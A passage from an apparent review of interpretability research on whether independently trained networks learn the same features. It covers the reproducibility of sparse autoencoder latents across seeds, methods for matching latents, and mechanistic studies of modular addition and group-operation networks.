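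If this is typical, networks trained from different seeds share many of the fine relations between inputs, although few of their individual neurons match closely. The shared information must then lie largely in combinations of neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate those combinations into features that they could match one by one.

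## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features each time

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call each entry a latent and treat it as a candidate feature.

One way to test whether two models have the same features is to check whether their dictionaries contain matching latents. This works only if training a dictionary twice on the same model gives the same latents, and often it doesn't.

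### Training a dictionary

Let *h* be the list of activations at one layer of the model for one token. The autoencoder first works out how active each latent is, and then adds up the latents' directions in proportion:

*z* = *σ*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The encoder weights *W*₁ determine which activations switch each latent on. Each column of the decoder weights *W*₂ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*. The function *σ* keeps the entries of *z* from going below zero and sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

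loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *α*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … )

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few latents at a time. Many newer dictionaries, called TopK dictionaries, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z* for each token.

A dictionary usually has far more latents than *h* has dimensions, which means many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. The random starting weights affect which one training produces.

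### Matching two dictionaries

A latent's number in the dictionary is arbitrary, like a unit's number in a layer, so researchers compare two latents by the cosine between their decoder directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions are very unlikely to meet this threshold, because in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions they are nearly always close to a right angle.

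The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one assignment prevents this. Suppose that latents A1 and A2 in one dictionary have these cosines with B1 and B2 in another:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one assignment chooses the pairs with the highest total, A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65, against 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00). The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment efficiently for thousands of latents.

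### Varying the instrument and varying the individual

Researchers can train two dictionaries on one fixed model, changing only the dictionary's random seed. Any disagreement then comes from the method, as when two people trace the same brain from the same images. Researchers can also train dictionaries on two separately trained models, which is more like comparing two brains. Disagreement may then come from the models, the method or both.

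People often cite comparisons of dictionaries trained on the same model as if they were comparisons between models, and vice versa. A low match rate between two dictionaries for one model limits what a comparison between models can find, but it is not evidence that different models have different features. If retraining a dictionary on one model reproduces 30% of its latents, two identical copies of that model would also score only 30%, so 25% would be a very good score for two different models.

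### Retraining the dictionary on one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but from different starting weights. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

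Latents without a partner could still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The latent assigned to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no partner in any of the other eight. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to recur.

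Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and took one as a reference. For each latent in the reference, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. About half, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in no more than 5%.

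This is much more encouraging than 30%, though the two figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose's rule was stricter. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) show the effect of size more directly in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They retrained dictionaries of three sizes on Gemini Embedding 2, which turns a whole text into one list of 3,072 numbers. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a dictionary of 15 latents, far smaller than Llama's, to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. Over five retrainings, an average of 93.3% of its latents matched, with a mean cosine of 0.886.

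| Model | Latents | Share matched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93.3% | Venhoff and colleagues |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 91.8% | Peng and colleagues |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 87.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 54.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
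| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The share falls steadily with size, but the number of matched latents rises. In the Gemini dictionaries it went from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. The extra latents are less reliable, however. Going from 512 to 4,096 latents added 3,584 entries and 3,094 matches, or 86%. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 added 28,672 entries and 14,292 matches, or 50%. (The largest dictionary also used twice as many latents per text, which may have contributed.)

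### Why some dictionaries hardly match at all

Even small dictionaries can differ greatly between runs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) describes dictionaries of only 1,024 latents, trained on a network that designs molecules. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its best match in another run was 0.237, barely above the 0.214 for random dictionaries, and fewer than 1% of latents passed 0.7. Yet the dictionaries reconstructed the activations very well, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that a dictionary's latents are reproducible.

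A shortage of data may be the reason. A S and colleagues had activations for only 32,054 molecules, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained each dictionary on a billion tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) directly compared training on large and small amounts of data, using a stricter threshold of 0.9. Dictionaries of 2,048 latents shared 30.7% of their latents after training on about 100 million activations, but only 0.34% after many passes over 12,288 activations. The match rate therefore depends partly on how much data the researchers used to train the dictionaries.

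More training reduces instability only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The matching rule can also lower the match rate. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) required two latents to be each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7, and found that only 1.1% to 3.9% qualified. Still, as the researchers removed more of a model's weights, the match rate changed in nearly the same way for every pair of seeds.

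### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by removing latents from the reconstruction and passing the result back to GPT-2. Unstable latents fire on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% versus 0.44%), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

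Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often, 39% of the time compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. A latent can be important even if its average effect is small. Removing one that fires on one token in a million will hardly change the average loss, even if it matters a great deal for that token. The latents involved in a rare behaviour may therefore be the kind that do not recur.

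Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but as a group they occupied similar regions of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish unstable latents from the rest by their directions. It worked about as well on dictionaries from other seeds as on the one from the seed it was trained on. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also approximated those of another run well.

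The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. The unstable latents effectively span about 60% of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a random vector's squared length on average. The classifier is better evidence because it would fail if the unstable latents lay in arbitrary directions each time.

### One space, two dictionaries

Two dictionaries can describe the same space perfectly and still have no matching latents. Take a space of four dimensions. One dictionary consists of the four axes:

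(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

The other consists of four vectors that are also at right angles to one another:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The axes and the second set of vectors each span the whole space, so their subspaces overlap completely. But the cosine between any axis and any vector in the second set is 0.5 or −0.5, so the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero. This is an example of basis ambiguity, in which different sets of directions span the same space.

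Training for sparsity is supposed to select one dictionary, but whether it does depends on the data. The activation (1, 1, 0, 0) is the sum of two axes and also of the first two vectors in the second dictionary. The activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) can also be written as the sum of two vectors from either dictionary. If the model produced only these three activations, a TopK dictionary with *k* = 2 would reconstruct them exactly with either set of vectors, so two runs could end with different latents.

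Suppose the model sometimes produces (1, 0, 0, 0). The first dictionary needs one latent to represent it. The second needs all four but is allowed only two, so its smallest possible squared error is 0.5. Training would then favour the axes. A dictionary can find individual features more easily if they sometimes occur alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations built from known features. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds found the eighty almost every time. Latents for the other twenty had about a 25% chance of reappearing and matched the true features poorly. Basis ambiguity is therefore enough to produce the pattern seen in GPT-2, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cause every unstable latent there.

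### Does a matched latent do the same thing?

Even latents that match across seeds may not be interchangeable. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, let the rest of the network run, and recorded how the output changed. Li did the same with the latent's one-to-one match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

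Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used dictionaries with random directions, so passing is evidence of a real match. But at the low end of the range, removing a latent in one dictionary rarely had the same effect as removing its match in another.

A cosine of 0.7 turns out to be a weak guarantee. At the layer where the latents act, the relative squared error between their contributions is:

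error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the cosine of the two directions, *ρ* measures how well their activity agrees across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given *c* and *ρ*, the smallest possible error is 1 − (*cρ*)². Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 51%, even if they are active on exactly the same tokens. An error of 25% or less requires *cρ* to be at least 0.87. Li's formula applies before the later layers have acted, but a rule based on it predicted, with at most 1.3% errors, which pairs would pass.

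Some published match rates would probably be much lower if researchers counted only latents with nearly the same effect. For groups of latents, this criterion could instead raise match rates, because removing a whole subspace could have the same effect even if two dictionaries split it differently.

### Comparing separately trained models

Comparing features between models needs a different kind of matching because, as with neurons, a direction in one model's activations has no fixed relation to the direction with the same coordinates in another's. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that two transformers trained on identical tasks from different seeds had activation spaces related by a rotation that looked completely random. The author reproduced the high decoder cosines, around 0.9, that others had reported between models, but disputes that they show the models learned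 the same features. Matching latents by their activity on the same inputs avoids the problem, because rotating a model's activations and its dictionary together leaves the latents' activity unchanged.

Interest in such comparisons grew after Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024) paired latents from different language models by the correlation of their activity and found significant similarities in the geometry of the paired latents. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, found corresponding latents across architectures, in a transformer and in Mamba, a language model without attention layers.

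More recently, Peng and colleagues matched dictionaries of 131,072 latents from two large embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. About 11,000 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for trade tariffs, trigonometric half-angle identities and milkvetch plants. So many matches on specific topics would be hard to explain unless the two models had learned similar distinctions.

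However, 11,000 is only 8% of the dictionary, and 27,000 is 21%. The other 79% to 92% may be unmatched partly because dictionaries vary between training runs, even on the same model. Retraining a dictionary a quarter of this size on the Gemini model alone reproduced only 54.5% of the latents, and the larger one would probably do worse. That figure came from comparing directions, not activity, so it can't be subtracted from these percentages to measure how much the models differ. To separate differences between the models from variation between training runs, researchers would have to retrain the large dictionaries on each model and match them by activity too.

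*PhysSAE* (2026) varied the network seed and the dictionary seed separately in networks that solve physics equations. The dictionaries were unstable, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents from different dictionary seeds on the same network. But a measure of how localised causal effects were within the network was stable across network seeds. Two networks can therefore share a property of their mechanism even when the individual latents researchers use to describe it don't recur.

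### Training one dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoided matching separate dictionaries by training one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent has to stand for the same thing in all of them. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned stretches that covered the same words.

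The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variance in the models' activations as separate dictionaries did. Its latents' activity was 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as the activity of latents from separate dictionaries matched afterwards. When the researchers encoded one model's activations and decoded them into another's, they recovered about 75% of the second model's variance on average, compared with about 80% when they used a model's own activations.

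Some of this agreement comes from the training itself, because the loss includes a term for how well each model's latents reconstruct the other models' activations, which rewards latents that the models can share. Ognev and colleagues accordingly claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these models. This is still informative, because forcing the models to share a dictionary should have made the reconstruction much worse if they represented very different things. But a shared dictionary could be a compromise among somewhat different sets of features, so it is weaker evidence that each model has these latents individually.

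### What are the latents?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practical way of dividing up the activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly advise researchers to present latents as "one valid approximate decomposition". On this view, two different dictionaries can both be valid, just as a map can divide a country by river basin or by county.

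Peng and colleagues argue instead that there are real features and that each dictionary contains an incomplete set of them. They assume that a model's activations are sums of at most *K* features from a fixed list. If the features occur in enough different combinations, they prove, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes need at least 2*K* entries at once. They also prove that a good dictionary of size *m* will contain every feature whose frequency *p* is high enough:

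*p* ≥ *C* × (combined frequency of all features after the *m* most common)

*C* is a constant. Common features should therefore appear in every dictionary, and rare ones in only some. If a dictionary has too few entries, a latent may combine several features. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. The largest dictionary had a separate latent for each.

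If the theory is right, latents in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones, and 72.6% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary reappeared in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, usually produced no shared components. These results are good evidence that the shared latents reflect something about the model. They are weaker evidence that every activation is a sum of such features, because a model with some definite features and some other kind of structure could also produce the same results.

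Gerasimov and colleagues' findings suggest that this other structure might be a concept, such as colour, that takes up several dimensions without any natural axes. Each dictionary's axes would then be arbitrary, and the subspace would be a better unit than the latent. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features that tend to occur together can look like such a concept.

These views may each be right about different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the stable share collapsed. This is evidence against the idea that all latents are merely convenient, because the stable latents in the trained model must depend on something it learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's latents still scored well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a latent is real. Nor do all latents seem to be individual features,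 since about 8% remained unstable however long the training lasted. The evidence for subspaces is better for those latents, though it comes mostly from one model and an artificial example.

### Making dictionaries more repeatable

The choice of method already makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of dictionary on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU learns a separate activity threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of *k*:

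| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The older L1 dictionaries were by far the most repeatable, but they reconstructed the activations least well. Dictionaries that reconstruct equally well can still differ in repeatability. A JumpReLU dictionary with 93 active latents explained as much variance as a TopK dictionary with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

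Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was much more stable. This selection resembles the rule that a fly cell type must recur in another brain. Both have the limitation that what they keep recurs partly because researchers selected it for recurring. Some latents also became less stable during the extra training, which suggests that directions peculiar to one run can help reconstruction.

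*Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests a method based on sparse coding. Across three seeds on the image model CLIP, the method was the most consistent of those compared, whether the researchers matched latents by direction or by their activity on 50,000 images.

Another approach, archetypal dictionaries, ties the latents to examples in the data. Li cites later work that traced the stability of these dictionaries to their initialisation and to the measure used to score them. Two dictionaries can agree simply because they started alike. Google DeepMind began every dictionary in Gemma Scope from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect this explains why other researchers found such good matches between layers.

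*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* shows how long this effect can last. Two dictionaries that started with the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order became less alike during training, but still shared 30% of their latents after 200 million activations. Dictionaries with different starting weights became more alike, but shared only 20%. Tests of a remedy should therefore use independent starting weights, and preferably also artificial data with known features, because a method could produce the same wrong latents every time.

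## Whether retrained networks learn the same algorithm

Two networks could carry out the same steps even if no neuron or latent in one has a counterpart in the other. To check whether they do, researchers need to know those steps, and for most networks nobody does. They have therefore trained small networks on mathematical tasks, for which they can test every possible input and try to work out the whole solution.

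### Adding numbers on a circle

The task researchers have studied most is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers usually replace 12, the modulus, with a prime number *p*. If *p* is 59, there are 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs. Researchers train the network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. The network often memorises the training pairs first and answers the others correctly only much later, a delay called grokking.

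In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds with a modulus of 113. It represents each number as a point on a circle. A frequency *k* sets how far round the circle each step goes. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The network then multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs, which gives the angle of their sum:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

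sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score, or logit:

score = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc* = cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A full turn around the circle leaves the score unchanged, so the sum wraps around automatically.

If a network uses only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. If *p* is 59 and *k* is 3, an answer that is off by 20 scores 0.99. At frequencies 17 and 44, the same answer scores 0.08 and 0.86. A network that adds the scores from all three frequencies gives it about 1.9, compared with 3 for the right answer. Nanda's networks used between three and eight frequencies.

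Networks of other designs also represent the numbers this way. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found the circle and calls it a "robust empirical regularity". *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images. The model had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, in networks with a modulus of 31, removing the strongest frequencies did more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen ones in all five seeds.

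### What the seed changes

Networks trained from different seeds use the same trigonometry but usually different frequencies. With a modulus of 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies, because *k* and 113 − *k* give equivalent circles. A network that uses five of them has about 3.8 million possible sets, so if the choice is random, two runs will almost never use the same set.

Two networks can follow the same steps and still give different scores. Suppose two networks each use five frequencies at equal strength and share two of them. The correlation between their scores, over all inputs and answers, is then 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, because scores from different frequencies are uncorrelated. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the average correlation between networks with different starting weights was 0.446. A modulus of 31 has 15 distinct frequencies, and if each network used seven of them at random, the expected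 correlation would be 7 ÷ 15, or about 0.47. Real networks are less uniform than these examples, but the low correlation is compatible with a shared algorithm.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a network's starting weights determine the frequencies it learns. It analyses a simplified network in which each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies at low strength. The frequencies grow in parallel, and the one with the largest starting weights and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and eventually dominates that neuron.

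In a network of 512 neurons trained with a modulus of 23, each neuron specialised in one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. In a network this wide, the seed determines what each neuron does but not which frequencies the network learns.

Each neuron's output contains the useful term, cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), and two noise terms that depend on the neuron's phase, meaning where its wave starts. The phases are spread evenly, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds up the neurons. He et al. proved that in an idealised version, when *a* and *b* differ, the final scores are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer, 4.75 for 2*a* and 2*b*, and −1 for everything else.

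Most of the networks in which researchers found only a few frequencies had a trainable embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns for each input. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that adding such an embedding, or a second hidden layer, made networks use only a handful of frequencies instead of all of them, though they don't know why. The network's design therefore affects whether two runs share the same features, even on the same task.

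Even training runs with the same seed can turn out differently, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that changing the order of summation, or the device used for training, could decide whether a run generalised. Across many seeds, the share of runs that generalised did not detectably change. Researchers who want to know what a design usually learns should therefore look at many runs.

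### Weak and strong universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this work to other groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two operations, *a* and *b*, and must output the single operation *ab* that has the same effect as doing both.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. Most groups have several representations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation. For reorderings, the simplest useful representation is the sign, which is 1 for reorderings made by an even number of swaps and −1 for those made by an odd number.

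Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks turn *a* and *b* into matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*), then multiply these to get *ρ*(*ab*). In their proposal, the networks score each answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*, because *ab* and *c*⁻¹ then cancel, leaving the identity matrix. Nanda's trigonometric method is a special case of this algorithm.

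They also split universality into two claims. Strong universality means all networks trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits. Weak universality means the same principles apply to all these networks, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

"A Toy Model of Universality" tested two architectures on seven mathematical groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used the paper's proposed algorithm, which supported weak universality. But the group representations that networks learned, their number, and the order in which they appeared during training varied between seeds, which is evidence against strong universality. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks.

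However, networks learned some representations more often than others. In 50 runs on the reorderings of five objects, networks most often learned two representations, typically the sign representation and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. None learned the six-dimensional one. A researcher who had studied only a few of these networks could therefore make a good guess about which representations the next one had learned, but couldn't be sure.

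### Two explanations of the same networks

The case for weak universality depends on having identified the right algorithm. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and two of the same groups in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that put a given object in a given position.

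In one example, a neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first reordering, depending on its coset, and one of the same five values from the second. The two values sum to zero if and only if the combined reordering puts a particular object in a particular position. The activation function turns negative totals into zero, so an output of zero could mean either a negative total or a total of zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed distinguishes the two cases. With enough such neurons, the network can determine where every object goes.

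Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. The two neurons together compute the absolute value of the total, so replacing the activation function with the absolute value should lower the loss. Across 128 networks, the replacement reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement. The test may not be specific to cosets, though, because He and colleagues made the same replacement in a network for modular addition, and that network also kept perfect accuracy.

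The other evidence is harder to reconcile with the matrix account. The activity of more than 99% of the neurons depended on cosets, and Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s. They also proved that a network that counts shared cosets would produce scores that correlate with the traces. This correlation had been one of the main pieces of evidence for the matrix account.

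Chughtai's group had therefore found something that recurs across networks, but had probably misdescribed it. Finding the same signature in every network can show that the signature is universal without showing that the explanation of it is right. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed another account and tested it with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove how accurate the network is with less computation than checking every input. The test is demanding because a vague or mistaken explanation won't shorten the proof.

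### The clock and the pizza

Researchers also disagree about modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda's method the clock and described a second method, the pizza. Both begin by placing the inputs on a circle. The clock then adds their angles, which requires multiplication. The pizza takes the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

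All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Each answer gets the score:

score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The first factor is that the pizza algorithm fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores zero. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since inputs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. One pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with a single circle and 91.4% with three. A clock network with three circles was right every time.

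The method a network learned depended mainly on its design. In a transformer, attention combines information from different positions in the input, using weights that the network calculates from the input. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero, where the weights are fixed and equal, to its normal level. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza method, and those with strong attention learned the clock method. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock method, and some networks seemed to combine the two.

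Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The criterion was strict, so some of the others may have had slightly distorted circles, but a few had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Circular embeddings may be less common than the literature suggests, because researchers tend to analyse the networks they already know how to explain.

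### A common description

Two papers with overlapping authors argue that the clock and the pizza are not really different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. The input to each neuron in the first hidden layer is approximately:

cos(*wa* + *φ*₁) + cos(*wb* + *φ*₂)

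If the phases *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are equal in every neuron, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the midpoint used in the pizza algorithm. Across all inputs, this activity forms a disc. If the phases are independent, the activity keeps the two angles separate and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

The supposed clock networks had discs like the pizza networks, including one that Zhong's group had trained and published. Across hundreds of networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. On a measure of distance between distributions, the clock and pizza networks were only about 0.02 apart, while each was 0.10 to 0.12 from a simpler network that adds the two embeddings directly. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side learned a torus instead.

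This is good evidence against the earlier view that the clock networks add the angles before the hidden layer. But Zhong and colleagues also distinguished the methods by their outputs, measuring how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. On their scale, 0 means that the distance completely determines the score. Their pizza network measured 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Two networks can start with the same disc and process it differently in later steps.

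McCracken and colleagues proposed a more abstract description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 90, because 7 × 13 = 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first narrows the number down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it down to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both sets.

These evenly spaced sets are cosets. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful ones, but a neuron can still respond to numbers that are close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and a few frequencies together single it out. With *m* frequencies chosen at random, they proved that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, if:

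*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) ÷ (ln(*π*/*δ*) − 1)

For a modulus of *n* = 59, with *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, five frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times larger needs only seven. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

### Discovering sameness or defining it

Any two networks that solve the same task fit the same description if it is general enough. The most general description, that the networks all "add numbers modulo *p*", leaves out how they do it. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-like response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. So if the neurons are already known to respond in waves, showing that their active inputs form approximate cosets is not further evidence that the networks are alike.

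Still, the definition does not guarantee two of their results. When they replaced neurons in many networks with fitted waves, accuracy usually did not fall. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that use them. The description is also false of networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn every frequency instead of a few.

Modular multiplication is a clearer case. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies, unlike networks trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this difference came from how they had ordered the numbers. With a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of some number *g*, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7 and *g* = 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which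 is 1. Arranging the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition on a circle, and a few frequencies stand out. The reordering could have failed to reveal a simple pattern, so its success is evidence that the two kinds of network do something similar.

The more general description also omits details that matter for some questions. It applies to both the clock and the pizza, so it can't be used to predict that a pizza network with one circle will fail on opposite inputs. Predicting which mistakes a damaged network will make requires distinguishing the two, but explaining why a few frequencies are enough does not.

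### Recurrent networks

The networks above process each input once. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every time step, which makes it more like a central pattern generator. Researchers often describe such networks by their fixed points, states of activity that stay the same from one step to the next. A network that has to remember three on-off signals needs 2³ = 8 stable fixed points.

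In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks* (2019), Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks of several designs on three simple tasks. The geometry of the activity differed between designs, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were largely the same. Measures that compare the geometry of representations would therefore have exaggerated how differently these networks worked.

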